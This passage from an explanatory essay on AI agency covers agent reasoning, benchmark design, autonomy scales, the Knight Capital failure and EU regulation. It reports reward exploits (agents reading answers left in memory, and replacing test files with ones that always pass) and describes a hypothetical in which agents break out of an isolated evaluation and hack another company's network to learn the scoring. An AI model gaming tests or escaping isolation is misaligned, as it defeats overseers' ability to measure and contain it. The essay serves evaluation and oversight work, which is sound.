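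| Setting | Airline tasks | Retail tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No extended reasoning | 33.2% | 78.3% |
| Extended reasoning | 41.2% | 77.0% |
| A tool for writing down thoughts between actions | 40.4% | 81.2% |
| The same tool, with instructions and examples for using it | 58.4% | – |

Reasoning at length helped with the airline's complicated rules but slightly hurt with the shop's simpler ones. The shop's 1.3-point drop alone could be chance, but the model also became less consistent, with its probability of succeeding in all five attempts falling from 58.3% to 54.8%. The largest gain came from telling the model what to check between actions, so the instructions mattered at least as much as having room to write.

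More reasoning can also lead an agent to act less. *The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined about 4,000 runs in which models tried to fix software bugs. Some models wrote long predictions of what a command would do instead of running it, and others gave up because they had concluded that a fix would fail. Runs with more of this behaviour solved fewer problems. In Brooks's terms, they relied on an internal model of the world instead of the world itself, even though checking would have been easy.

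The same work shows why developers still pay for reasoning. OpenAI's o1 solved 29.1% of the problems with high reasoning effort, for about 1,400 US dollars, and 21.0% with low effort, for about 400. Running the low-effort version twice and keeping the attempt with less overthinking solved 27.3% for about 800 dollars. Both settings include some reasoning, so the comparison measures only the benefit of adding more. The exact scores are also unreliable because the problems came from SWE-bench Verified, which has faulty tests.

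None of these comparisons removes reasoning completely. With extended reasoning turned off, a model may still reason internally or explain itself in an ordinary message to the customer. It loses the chance to write down an intermediate result and use it in later steps. Writing down results this way resembles the extra ticks in Sokoban, except that people can read what the model wrote. Developers have since replaced all of these models, and newer ones may have learned in training to do without steps that older ones had to write out.

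### Where the lack of reasoning matters

Acting without reasoning seems to work best when the current percept, with a little memory, is enough to identify a good action, and when the agent can easily correct its mistakes. Brooks's robots had both advantages. Chess offers only the first, and a huge amount of training replaced most of what search provides there. The lack of reasoning matters most when a choice can't be undone, its results come much later, and the situation differs from anything in training in a way that changes the right action.

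An agent that doesn't reason can handle a very large number of possible situations, as the chess networks do. It can also complete a long task if every step leaves visible evidence of what to do next. For example, the model that corrects a misspelt company name can search the files again after each change to find the misspellings that remain.

It is harder to tell whether a good action in a difficult situation was stored or computed. Monroe and Chalmers describe a chess position in which their network gave a 37% probability to a pawn move that trapped a rook. When they removed another pawn so that the trap no longer worked, the probability fell below 5%. The network responded to the detail that mattered, but it might have done so either by recognising a familiar pattern of trapped rooks or by checking the rook's escape squares one by one.

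A better experiment would vary how far ahead the crucial detail lies. In Sokoban, researchers could make pairs of puzzles that differ by a single wall. The obvious first push would be safe in one puzzle but lead to a dead end after 5, 10 or 20 moves in the other. They would keep all dead ends of this type out of the training puzzles, then give the network different numbers of ticks before its first push.

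If the network works out the consequences, it should need more ticks to avoid more distant dead ends, whereas extra ticks should make little difference if it retrieves a response to how the puzzle looks. The researchers could then alter the network's internal route near the dead end without changing the board. If the network chose its *first* push because of where the route led, that push should change.

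A negative result would be harder to interpret for a network that can't take extra time. The chess transformer always runs the same number of layers, so it has to do any looking ahead in one pass. Ruoss and colleagues compared smaller transformers with equal numbers of parameters. Those with 8 or more layers solved about 80% of a set of puzzles, while one with 4 layers solved about 40%. This is consistent with the networks computing moves in several steps, but deeper networks may also be better at recognising patterns. Jenner and colleagues (2024) found more direct evidence of looking ahead inside an earlier chess network of the same kind as Monroe and Chalmers's, which suggests that at least some moves that seem immediate involve more than retrieval.

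## Testing scripts and agents

People who deploy a network need to know what it will do, whether or not it looks ahead. They can learn a lot about a script by reading its code, but to learn how an agent in a closed loop will behave, they have to run it, because its own actions determine which situations it encounters.

### Counting the paths through a script

Suppose the invoice script checks the same ten yes-or-no conditions on every invoice. There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ paths through the program, and a tester could try them all. With twenty conditions, there are over a million paths. The tester could still try every branch with only two invoices, one that meets every condition and one that meets none. But those two might miss a fault that appears only when, say, a foreign invoice is also a refund. The tester can read the code to find which branches use the same data, and therefore which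 combinations need a test.

A script can pass tests of every path and still break later when something outside it changes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents use ordinary desktop software. Its scoring scripts located items on websites by their labels in the page's code. Changes to the websites had since broken 13 of the 46 tasks that use the Chrome browser, which made the leading open-source agent's score on those tasks 28 percentage points too low.

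Recorded situations are a poor test of an agent. If the model that corrects a misspelt company name opens the wrong folder, what it reads next depends on that mistake and won't appear in recordings of successful runs. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that two almost identical policies can end up in quite different situations because they differ on the first move.

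Evaluators therefore give the agent a working environment. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) runs the agent with the simulated customers described earlier, then compares the company's final database with the correct one. An agent can pass by any route that produces the correct database, including doing nothing when no change is needed.

### How errors add up

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time sounds reliable. But if a task takes 20 steps and any wrong step ruins it, the chance of success is only

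$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36.$$

This assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never repairs one. In a closed loop, the agent may see that a step has failed and try it again. Suppose it notices a share $c$ of its errors in time and repeats each of those steps once, with the same 95% chance of success. It then completes each step with probability

$$0.95 + 0.05 \times c \times 0.95.$$

If an agent notices 80% of its errors and retries those steps once, each step succeeds 98.8% of the time and the whole task 79% of the time. Halving the error rate without retries would raise the task's success rate only to 60%. Retrying helps less if some errors are irreversible, such as a payment to a fraudster, or if the second attempt fails for the same reason as the first.

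Recovery can be very simple. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that prompts a language model for code, runs the example tests, and prompts it again if they fail, up to five times. One version made the model's answers slightly more random with each attempt. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, this version was about as accurate as the best of three much more elaborate agents, one of which cost over 50 times as much. The models are now out of date, and Kapoor and colleagues accept that elaborate methods may help with harder problems. The program also had example tests to determine when it should stop. In a task without such a signal, a retry loop would have no way to identify which answers to reject.

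Agents often fail the same tasks from one run to the next. In Anthropic's experiment with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on τ-bench, the model without extended reasoning solved 78.3% of the retail tasks in a single attempt. If every task had the same chance of success and the attempts were independent, it would have solved only $0.783^5$, or 29%, of the tasks in all five of five attempts. The actual figure was 58.3%, so the failures must have been concentrated in certain tasks. Evaluators need repeated runs to find out which ones.

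### Changing the environment on purpose

Very different systems may behave the same way in ordinary runs. Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects, so one possible test is to change those effects and see whether the policy changes.

A cart might carry parcels through a warehouse to a loading bay. Its controller could be a script, a frozen policy trained in that warehouse, a learner that keeps adjusting its policy in response to rewards, or a planner that searches a map for a route. The table gives the behaviour to expect from a typical controller of each kind under four changes that an evaluator could make one at a time.

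| Change | Script | Frozen policy | Learner | Planner | What would leave the matter undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse an action's effect, so that "left" turns the cart right | Keeps turning the wrong way | Keeps turning the wrong way | Fails at first, then improves over many trips | Fails until it corrects its model, then changes all its routes | Immediate success, because a programmer or the training may have prepared the system for this change |
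| Move the goal to another bay | Goes to the old bay, unless it reads the bay's position from a setting | Goes to the old bay if the bay never moved in training | Goes to the old bay until that stops paying | Goes to the new bay as soon as its map shows the move | Going to the old bay, if the system had no way to find out about the move |
| Block the usual route | Takes a written alternative or stops | Gets stuck, unless it met similar obstacles in training | Finds a detour by trial and error | Chooses a detour before it sets off, if its map shows the block | Taking a familiar detour, which any of the four could do |
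| Feed a false percept, such as a wall that isn't there | Treats the wall as real, unless it has a written check | Treats the wall as real, unless it trained with faulty sensors | Treats the wall as real, then may learn to ignore that sensor | Plans around the wall, unless its map or another sensor contradicts it | Avoiding the wall, if the system had no other evidence |

The results are more informative if someone chooses the changes after the system is finished and doesn't reveal them to its developers. Otherwise, the system may succeed only because a programmer foresaw the change. The evaluator should also record the first trip separately, because a learner and a planner may both end up using the new bay, but only the planner should go there before any trip has earned a reward.

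A frozen policy with stored state, such as the tool-calling model, can appear to learn during a single run, so the evaluator should also restart it with an empty record and repeat the test.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports tests of this kind on GPT-OSS-20B, a language model that reasoned in writing before each move across a grid. Rotating the grid, or swapping the start with the goal, did not significantly change its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. Removing the door but leaving the key revealed a fault that only moving the goal would have missed. The agent still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key.

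### Wrong goals without reasoning

A system can also pass every ordinary test because what it pursues happens to coincide with what its designers wanted. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this with a video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for touching a coin. In training, the levels varied but the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the trained network generally ignored it and skilfully made its way to the end.

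The network might have learned to go right, or to go to the wall at the end. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues let the player walk through that wall. The player kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. But the part of the network that estimated future reward gave the highest value to standing at the wall. An evaluator who looked only at those estimates would have wrongly predicted that the player would stop there.

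The network chose each move from the current screen, without written reasoning or a programmed search. Its behavior in CoinRun could reasonably be described as a habit of going right, with no goal. That description fits a second experiment less well. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where a piece of cheese was always in the upper right corner, then moved the cheese. The agent still found its way to the corner, which takes different turns in different mazes.

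Varied training made this failure less common. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could cope with coins anywhere in the level. But developers have to know which feature to vary, and in a more complex environment they may not.

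A success rate can make this failure look like partial success. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on correcting the problem, an agent with standard training got the coin in 59.13% of levels where the coin had moved. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. The paper's method let the agent keep learning in the new levels without any information about rewards, and that agent sometimes went back for a coin where the standard one got stuck.

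Reward exploits are a separate problem. The CoinRun agent scored badly on the reward its designers had chosen, whereas an agent that exploits a reward scores well because the designers rewarded the wrong thing. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the best-known case in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), a blog post for OpenAI. In a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets, a trained agent kept circling to hit the same targets as they reappeared and didn't finish the race. KernelBench, a more recent test of writing code for graphics processors, gave agents a similar opportunity by leaving the correct answers in the processor's memory, where a submitted program could read them.

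Neither failure requires any reasoning. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior led to reward in training, whether or not the system can compare that behavior with what its designers wanted. A developer therefore has no reason to skip these tests just because a system is too simple to plan.

### Benchmarks that a script can pass

Faulty scoring can also reward a system that does nothing. In some τ-bench tasks, the customer asks for something the company's rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the database should end up unchanged. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned only empty responses would pass 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o had passed 35% of the airline tasks.

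This also affects the comparison of reasoning settings in the previous section. If Anthropic used the same airline tasks and scoring, an agent that did nothing would have scored higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning (33.2%) and close to the same model with it (41.2%). Some of the apparent benefit of reasoning might then come from the model leaving the database unchanged more often.

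Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. In seven, a system could succeed without the ability being tested, or fail despite having it. Seven had scoring that didn't reliably reflect success, and the two groups overlapped. On SWE-Lancer, where agents earn notional wages for programming work, an agent could score 100% by replacing the test files with a test that always passes. KernelBench overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points because it varied the numbers in its test inputs but never their shape or layout in memory.

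Scripts written for particular tasks can also do well. In 2024, the agent STeP led WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on copies of real websites, with a score of 35.8%, more than ten points ahead of the next-best agent. Kapoor and colleagues found that STeP's developers had written rules for specific tasks in the benchmark. To open a user's profile, for example, STeP added "/user/" and the user's name to the site's address, a rule that would stop working if the site changed its addresses. This was a sensible design because the developers had set out to build reusable procedures for known tasks, but the score gave little indication of how STeP would do on an unfamiliar site.

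Kapoor and colleagues note that a lookup table could in principle get full marks on many agent benchmarks. They recommend that the more general an agent is supposed to be, the more its secret test should differ from the examples its developers can see. The test for an agent that books flights should include sites whose layout has changed, while the test for an agent meant to do anything on the web should include entirely new tasks. Only 5 of the 17 benchmarks they examined had a secret test that met this standard or a stated plan for one.

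An agent's score also depends on the software around the model. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) compared agents built for one kind of task with general-purpose agents that used the same models. The specialised agents did consistently better on all three benchmarks used for the comparison. The paper also found that agents often ran into bugs in the surrounding software or in the benchmark itself, so a low score may not be due to the model.

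In *τ^τ-Bench*, a more recent benchmark (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), an AI developer builds a customer-service agent using a business's records, some existing code and a client it can question. The finished agent then serves simulated customers that the developer has never encountered. Agents built by the best developer, Claude Opus 5, passed 23.9% of these simulations. AI developers tended to deliver the first design that ran, asked the client almost nothing, and tried few alternatives. A do-nothing agent's score on the same simulations would help to show how much of the 23.9% reflects useful work.

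### Measuring how directed behaviour is

A system's success rate depends on both what it can do and what it pursues. MacDermott and colleagues try to measure the second by asking how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it favours actions leading to a certain goal than by assuming that it chooses at random.

In their example, a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or its right, and it goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The measure considers agents that pursue the cheese with different degrees of consistency and picks the one that best predicts the mouse, which here also goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The score is the average logarithm of the probabilities this agent gives to the mouse's choices, minus the same average for a coin toss:

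$$(0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) - \ln 0.5 \approx -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.$$

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible value for one choice between two options. The one-line script "go to the side with the cheese" gets the same score, so the measure can't separate scripts from agents. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, although MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make its score negative.

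CoinRun would cause a more serious difficulty because reaching the coin and reaching the far right always go together in the training levels, so both goals predict the network's choices equally well. They predict different choices only when the coin is moved. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure describes behaviour in the conditions tested, and suggest using interventions to tell real goals from accidental ones.

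An evaluator must also decide which results can count as the system's "goal", because any system that always gives the same response to the same input gets the highest score if its own output can count. The calculation is harder when other agents are involved. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice competing for the same cheese, where the best move for each depends on what the other will do. The computation needed for an exact solution grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. A customer-service agent faces a similar problem whenever it talks to a person.

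The score in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, described earlier, allows for differences in ability by first testing the parts of a task. If $R$ is the system's average result on the whole task, $R_0$ the result of acting at random, and $R^*$ the result that its performance on the parts would allow, the score is

$$\frac{R - R_0}{R^* - R_0}.$$

For example, a model might have to measure several blocks with an unreliable ruler, then build the tallest tower it can from two of them. Suppose random choices give 15 cm on average, the model could average 17.5 cm given how well it measures, and it actually averages 16.5 cm. Its score is (16.5 − 15)/(17.5 − 15) = 0.6.

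Most of the models tested in early 2025 scored below 1 on at least some tasks. They all took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first stage of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once before moving on. In another test, the tower fell partway through, and the models could either rebuild it or give up. This test comes close to measuring the recovery that the 36% calculation leaves out.

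The method assumes that a model tries its hardest at the separate parts, which nobody can check directly. It also measures only how much a model pursues the goal in its instructions. A model that stops early to save time may be pursuing a different goal learned in training, which the method would not measure. A script that always took ten measurements and stacked the two tallest blocks would probably score close to 1.

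When an agent writes no reasoning, an evaluator can examine only its actions and internal activations. Researchers used both to test GPT-OSS-20B on grids. They trained probes on the model's activations and recovered a rough map of where the model represented itself and the goal. Its moves were broadly consistent with that map. Such a map can help explain a failure, because an agent that goes to the wrong square after misjudging the goal's location needs a different correction from one that locates the goal correctly but goes elsewhere.

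## Oversight, responsibility and the law

Once a system is in use, somebody has to decide how closely people should watch it, which of its actions need permission, and who can stop it. Some people think these decisions should depend on agency, so that a system needs more oversight the more it works out its own course of action. Others think they should depend on what the system can reach and change, however it chooses its actions. Both views support close oversight of a language model with access to a company's accounts, since the model is an agent by most definitions and can do a lot of damage. They differ more on the invoice script, which can send out the same money but follows rules that people wrote.

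The first argument for basing oversight on agency concerns approval. Before the invoice script runs, a manager can read its branches and approve them. Foster argues that nobody can do this for the tool-calling model, because its course of action doesn't exist yet. Limits, permissions and monitoring therefore have to apply while it runs. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) makes the related argument that a chatbot often causes harm only when a person acts on its output, for example by running malicious code it wrote, whereas an agent can cause harm directly.

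### Four ways to grade agency

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies to sort their own agents by risk, traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. Newer schemes for AI differ in what they grade.

In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), Chan and colleagues list four characteristics that go with increasing agency, especially in combination:

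- underspecification, or how far the system can reach a goal without anyone specifying how;
- directness of impact, or how far its actions affect the world without a person in between;
- goal-directedness, or how far it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective;
- long-term planning, or how far its makers designed or trained it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or to predict far ahead.

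Even the last of these doesn't require written reasoning. A tool-calling model's decisions depend on one another because each call responds to the results of earlier ones.

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade a system separately from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, and match oversight to each grade. A system with little autonomy may need only periodic review, while a highly autonomous one may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it. If a system's goal is simple, people can check it by comparing outputs with instructions, but checking a complex goal may require looking inside the system.

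Efficacy is a system's power to affect its surroundings, so this scheme grades reach as well as agency. The grade depends on how much the system can affect them and on whether it acts in a simulation, through people, or directly on physical things. A system with limited power gets a 1 in a simulation and a 3 in the physical world. A plain thermostat would therefore get a 3, the same grade that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools. AlphaGo gets a 1 because it can only change the state of a game.

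*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role. At level 1 the user is an operator who directs the work, and at level 2 a collaborator who shares it. At level 3 the agent leads but consults the user about preferences and expertise. At level 4 it needs the user only to approve consequential actions or remove obstacles. At level 5 the user can watch and press an emergency off-switch, but can't otherwise intervene. Developers can place the same model with the same tools at any level, so Feng, McDonald and Zhang treat autonomy as a design decision. In their example, a program that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has little agency and a lot of autonomy.

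In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, rank how much a model controls the flow of a program. At the lowest level, the program only processes or prints the model's output. At successively higher levels, the model chooses between two paths, chooses which function to run and with what inputs, and decides what to do next and whether to continue. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

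Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should build systems at the top level, because the risks to people grow as people give up control. They reviewed product descriptions, surveys, case studies and news reports, and sorted the evidence by values such as safety and privacy. This is a reasonable way to identify risks, but it doesn't measure how often harm happens at each level. It is also unclear which systems they would rule out. In their table, the top level includes any model that creates and runs new code, but in the text they call a system fully autonomous only if it does so "beyond predefined constraints". A coding agent confined to a sealed test computer fits only the description in the table.

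None of these schemes was made for thermostats, but grading one alongside a tool-calling model shows how much they differ:

| Scheme | Plain thermostat | Language model calling tools in a loop, without written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Direct impact and a measurable objective, but almost no underspecification or planning | Probably high on all four characteristics if it can change things without approval |
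| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Autonomy 1, efficacy 3, goal complexity 1, generality 1 | About 3 on each, perhaps 4 for goal complexity |
| *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* | Close to level 5 once somebody has set the temperature | Level 4 if it asks before consequential actions, level 5 if users can only watch it |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Not on the scale, because it contains no model | Fourth of five levels, or the top if it runs code it has written |

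The thermostat's autonomy is 1 out of 5 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, where the lowest grades depend on how many tasks a system can do by itself. It is close to 5 on Feng, McDonald and Zhang's scale, where the levels depend on how much the system involves its user. A law that required continuous monitoring "from level 4" would be unclear unless it named the scale.

Leaving out written reasoning hardly changes the model's grades. It might lower the grade for goal complexity by a point, since Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a higher grade than ChatGPT-3.5 partly for its stronger reasoning. But it makes the model harder to supervise, because a person or program monitoring it can see only the calls and their results.

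### What the AI Agent Index counts

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, needed a yes-or-no test, because they had to decide which products to document. A product had to meet four criteria for agency:

- autonomy, meaning at least level 2 on the scale of user roles;
- goal complexity, which in practice meant that it could reliably make at least three tool calls by itself and work from a high-level request without step-by-step instructions;
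- interaction with its environment, which in practice meant write access to a computer and the ability to choose tools;
- generality, meaning that it could handle vague instructions and adapt to new tasks.

None of these criteria requires reasoning. A script can also easily make three tool calls and have write access. The invoice script makes more than three calls for a typical invoice and writes to the company's ledger, but it fails the test because it can't work from a high-level request, choose its tools, or take on a new task.

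Staufer and colleagues began with 95 candidates and kept 30, after also requiring that each product be influential and publicly available. Thirteen of the 30 are products for businesses, which typically let customers build workflows with a model acting at some of the steps. Many of these would count as workflows rather than agents under Anthropic's distinction. The Index describes the most capable agent a customer could readily set up, so a product's inclusion doesn't show that every company using it is running an agent.

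The person who lays out the steps for these products may not watch them run. During design, a person chooses the triggers, actions and safeguards by hand. After that, a new e-mail or a database change can start the system, which often runs at levels 3 to 5 with nobody involved.

Twenty of the 30 products had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four that run autonomously had none, including n8n, the workflow platform that Tang and colleagues studied. Twelve offered no monitoring of use, or only told users when they reached a usage limit. Staufer and colleagues relied on public information and did not test the products, so some may have controls that their makers never described.

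They also put several products at level 5, although *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and scales, reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. Both statements can be true. A browser agent that takes no input from its user during a task is at level 5 on the scale of user roles, but it can't do every task without oversight, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel require for full autonomy.

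### A script that lost 460 million dollars

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that agents which carry out predefined workflows may need minimal oversight. The failure of Knight Capital's trading software in 2012 is a strong counterexample. Knight was a US brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. This account comes from the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) issued by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying most of the SEC's findings.

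Knight's order router, SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It contained a function called Power Peg, which had counted the shares already traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to a different part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

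In July 2012, Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers to replace Power Peg. The new code reused the switch that had turned Power Peg on. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. When customers' orders arrived on August 1, the switch started Power Peg on that server. Power Peg had once been part of a closed loop, because a counter tracked how many shares had been bought or sold. Without the counter, the router kept sending orders regardless of how many shares it had already traded.

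In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with unwanted positions worth billions of dollars and lost over 460 million dollars. The trades also moved prices for everyone else. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by over 10%.

The SEC found that Knight lacked several quite ordinary controls:

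- No control compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and no procedure stopped the router when it behaved abnormally.
- The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of 2 million dollars, but exceeding it did not stop any orders.
- The main monitoring tool sent no alerts and did not display the limits, so the people watching had to know them already.
- Knight did not require a second technician to check new code on the router.
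- Staff had no instructions for responding to such an emergency. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

Before the market opened, an internal system had also sent 97 e-mails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Staff didn't generally read such messages, and nobody acted on them.

Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly 7.5 million dollars because a trading desk used leftover test data to quote prices. It responded by changing the system involved and adding an item to a checklist. This was much like adding one branch to a script, because it addressed that failure but left the router unchanged.

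People wrote every rule that the order describes, and the router would score low on most measures of agency. It isn't on Mitchell and colleagues' scale. It doesn't fit Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's grades for efficacy either, because electronic share trading is not a simulation, doesn't need a person to carry out each trade, and doesn't move physical objects. The same is true of bank payments and changes to files, so their scheme needs another category for these actions.

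The SEC's market access rule avoids these difficulties. It requires brokers with market access to have controls against erroneous orders and orders that exceed set financial limits, regardless of how their software generates orders. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the case, its first enforcement action under the rule.

### Agents that break out of a test

An agent could cause a very different kind of failure. Suppose a developer runs a cybersecurity evaluation of several hundred agents on computers that are supposed to be isolated. The agents find a gap in the isolation, exchange messages through an unauthorised channel, and break into another company's network to find out how the evaluation is scored.

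A second technician could have found the fault at Knight before the market opened and prevented the failure. Reading the software around the agents in this example would probably not reveal the attack beforehand, because nobody wrote its steps. The developer would need effective isolation, monitoring of messages between agents, and a quick way to stop hundreds of agents at once. Knight also needed a quick way to stop its software. Such a control works from outside the system, whatever the system is doing.

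How much oversight a system needs depends more on what it can reach and change than on whether it is an agent. The distinction matters more for choosing controls that will work, because code review and branch testing can catch many of a script's faults before it runs, while an agent needs more checks during the run.

An agent's reach is also harder to measure than a script's. An engineer can usually work out what a script will do with its access, but an agent may use its access in ways nobody considered, or find access nobody meant to give it. Engineers can be wrong about scripts too, as Knight's staff were about Power Peg. It is safer to judge both scripts and agents by everything their permissions allow, and to judge agents also by what they could reach if their isolation failed.

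Requiring a person's approval is a limited safeguard because, as Feng, McDonald and Zhang note, people who approve many requests may stop reading them. They also compare an agent that can earn money by itself with one that needs a simple approval to do so, and conclude that the two carry similar risks, although the second is a level lower on their scale of autonomy. They propose that an independent body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. Each certificate would also be limited to one set of tools and one environment, so a developer who gave the agent access to a database would have to renew it.

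### What the EU calls an AI system

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, applies to "AI systems", whether or not they are agents. The Act's definition, quoted in *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), describes a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy and may adapt after deployment. To pursue explicit or implicit objectives, the system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions, which can affect physical or virtual environments. The word "may" makes adaptation optional, so a policy that stays fixed after deployment can qualify.

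Under the Act, AI systems differ from other software mainly in their capacity for inference. One of the Act's introductory recitals excludes systems that run on rules defined solely by people. Under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines on the definition, published in February 2025, inference can take place while developers build a system, so training a network on data counts. Drawing conclusions from encoded knowledge, as some expert systems do, can also count, but ordinary data processing that follows explicit instructions does not.

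Inference in this sense differs from reasoning. The guidelines also exclude systems based on classical heuristics, such as a chess program that searches through moves and scores positions without having learned from data. Such a program reasons in the sense that it searches possible futures. The chess transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained runs no search, but it would count as an AI system because it learned its rule from data.

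The six systems introduced at the start come out as follows:

| System | AI system under the Act? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll program | No; people wrote all its rules | Only on the widest definition |
| Thermostat | No; a designer wrote its rule | Yes, if sensing and acting in a loop is enough |
| Invoice script | No, as long as people wrote every branch | On most views no, though its retries form a small loop |
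| Frozen game-playing policy | Yes; training produced its rule | Disputed, because it can't adapt if someone swaps the buttons |
| Language-model workflow | Yes; it contains a trained model | No, if the model must choose the steps |
| Language model calling tools in a loop | Yes | Yes, on most views |

A thermostat can thus be an agent without being an AI system, and an e-mail workflow can be an AI system without being an agent. Small changes can also affect whether a program meets the Act's definition of an AI system. If the owners of the invoice script added a trained model to read handwritten bills, the script would probably meet it, even if every later step stayed the same. Two programs might even contain identical rules, but if an engineer typed the rules for one and software learned them from past invoices for the other, only the second would clearly involve inference. Butlin's distinction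 between an agent and its mimic similarly depends on history.

Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most of the Act's requirements apply only to high-risk AI systems. These are certain regulated products and their safety components, and systems intended for use in eight areas, including education and the administration of justice. The EU has postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

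In classifying risk, the Act considers what a system can affect more than its agency. A workflow that calls a model once to rank college applicants would probably be high-risk, while an agent that reorganises a company's files might not be. But the Act covers only systems that infer. A trading router like Knight's would fall outside it if people wrote all the router's rules, no matter how many shares it could buy. Only other laws, such as financial regulation, would then apply.

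### Official guidance on agents

The Commission has also published an answer on how the Act treats agents, which Gardhouse and colleagues quote. According to the Commission, an AI agent contains at least a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and is an AI system because it usually also has some form of interface. The frozen game-playing policy is an AI system, and some philosophers and computer scientists would call it an agent, but it would not be an agent in the Commission's sense.

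The same general-purpose agent might sort files one day and job applications the next, so its intended use does little to determine whether it is high-risk. Under draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant documents. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough if the rest of the material shows that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

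Agency matters more in the EU's voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. Developers who follow the code and make the most capable models have to assess risks that include losing control of a model. They also have to test models with tools and surrounding software, which can reveal behaviour that single questions would miss.

Singapore published a governance framework specifically for agentic AI in January 2026. According to Raji and Bashir, it applies the term "agentic AI" to systems that use AI agents to plan several steps towards a set goal. It acknowledges that there is no consensus on what an agent is, and says that agents *usually* plan and act with some independence. Because of the word "usually", a model that calls tools without writing out a plan could still count as an agent.

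Raji and Bashir found no other formal framework dedicated to agentic AI, and none from the United States or the EU. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards institute, was published in 2023 and covers AI in general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that both this framework and the EU's AI Act match safeguards to the level of risk, and they think both would benefit from closer attention to the properties of agents.

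### Who answers for a choice that nobody wrote

Anthropic has twice put its Claude model in charge of an office vending machine. Gardhouse and colleagues report that when the second version ran at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, it lost over 1,000 dollars, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish, although no programmer had written a rule for ordering fish. The losses were small, but an agent with access to a company's accounts could make an equally unexpected choice with much more money.

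The EU's AI Act divides responsibility among the company that provides the model, the company that builds a system with it, and the organisation that uses the system. This is sensible for a product with a fixed purpose, but with an agent, each party may know only part of what it will do. Staufer and colleagues describe this problem in HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents. HubSpot can't anticipate every use, and its customers can't inspect the model, so neither fully controls the finished agent.

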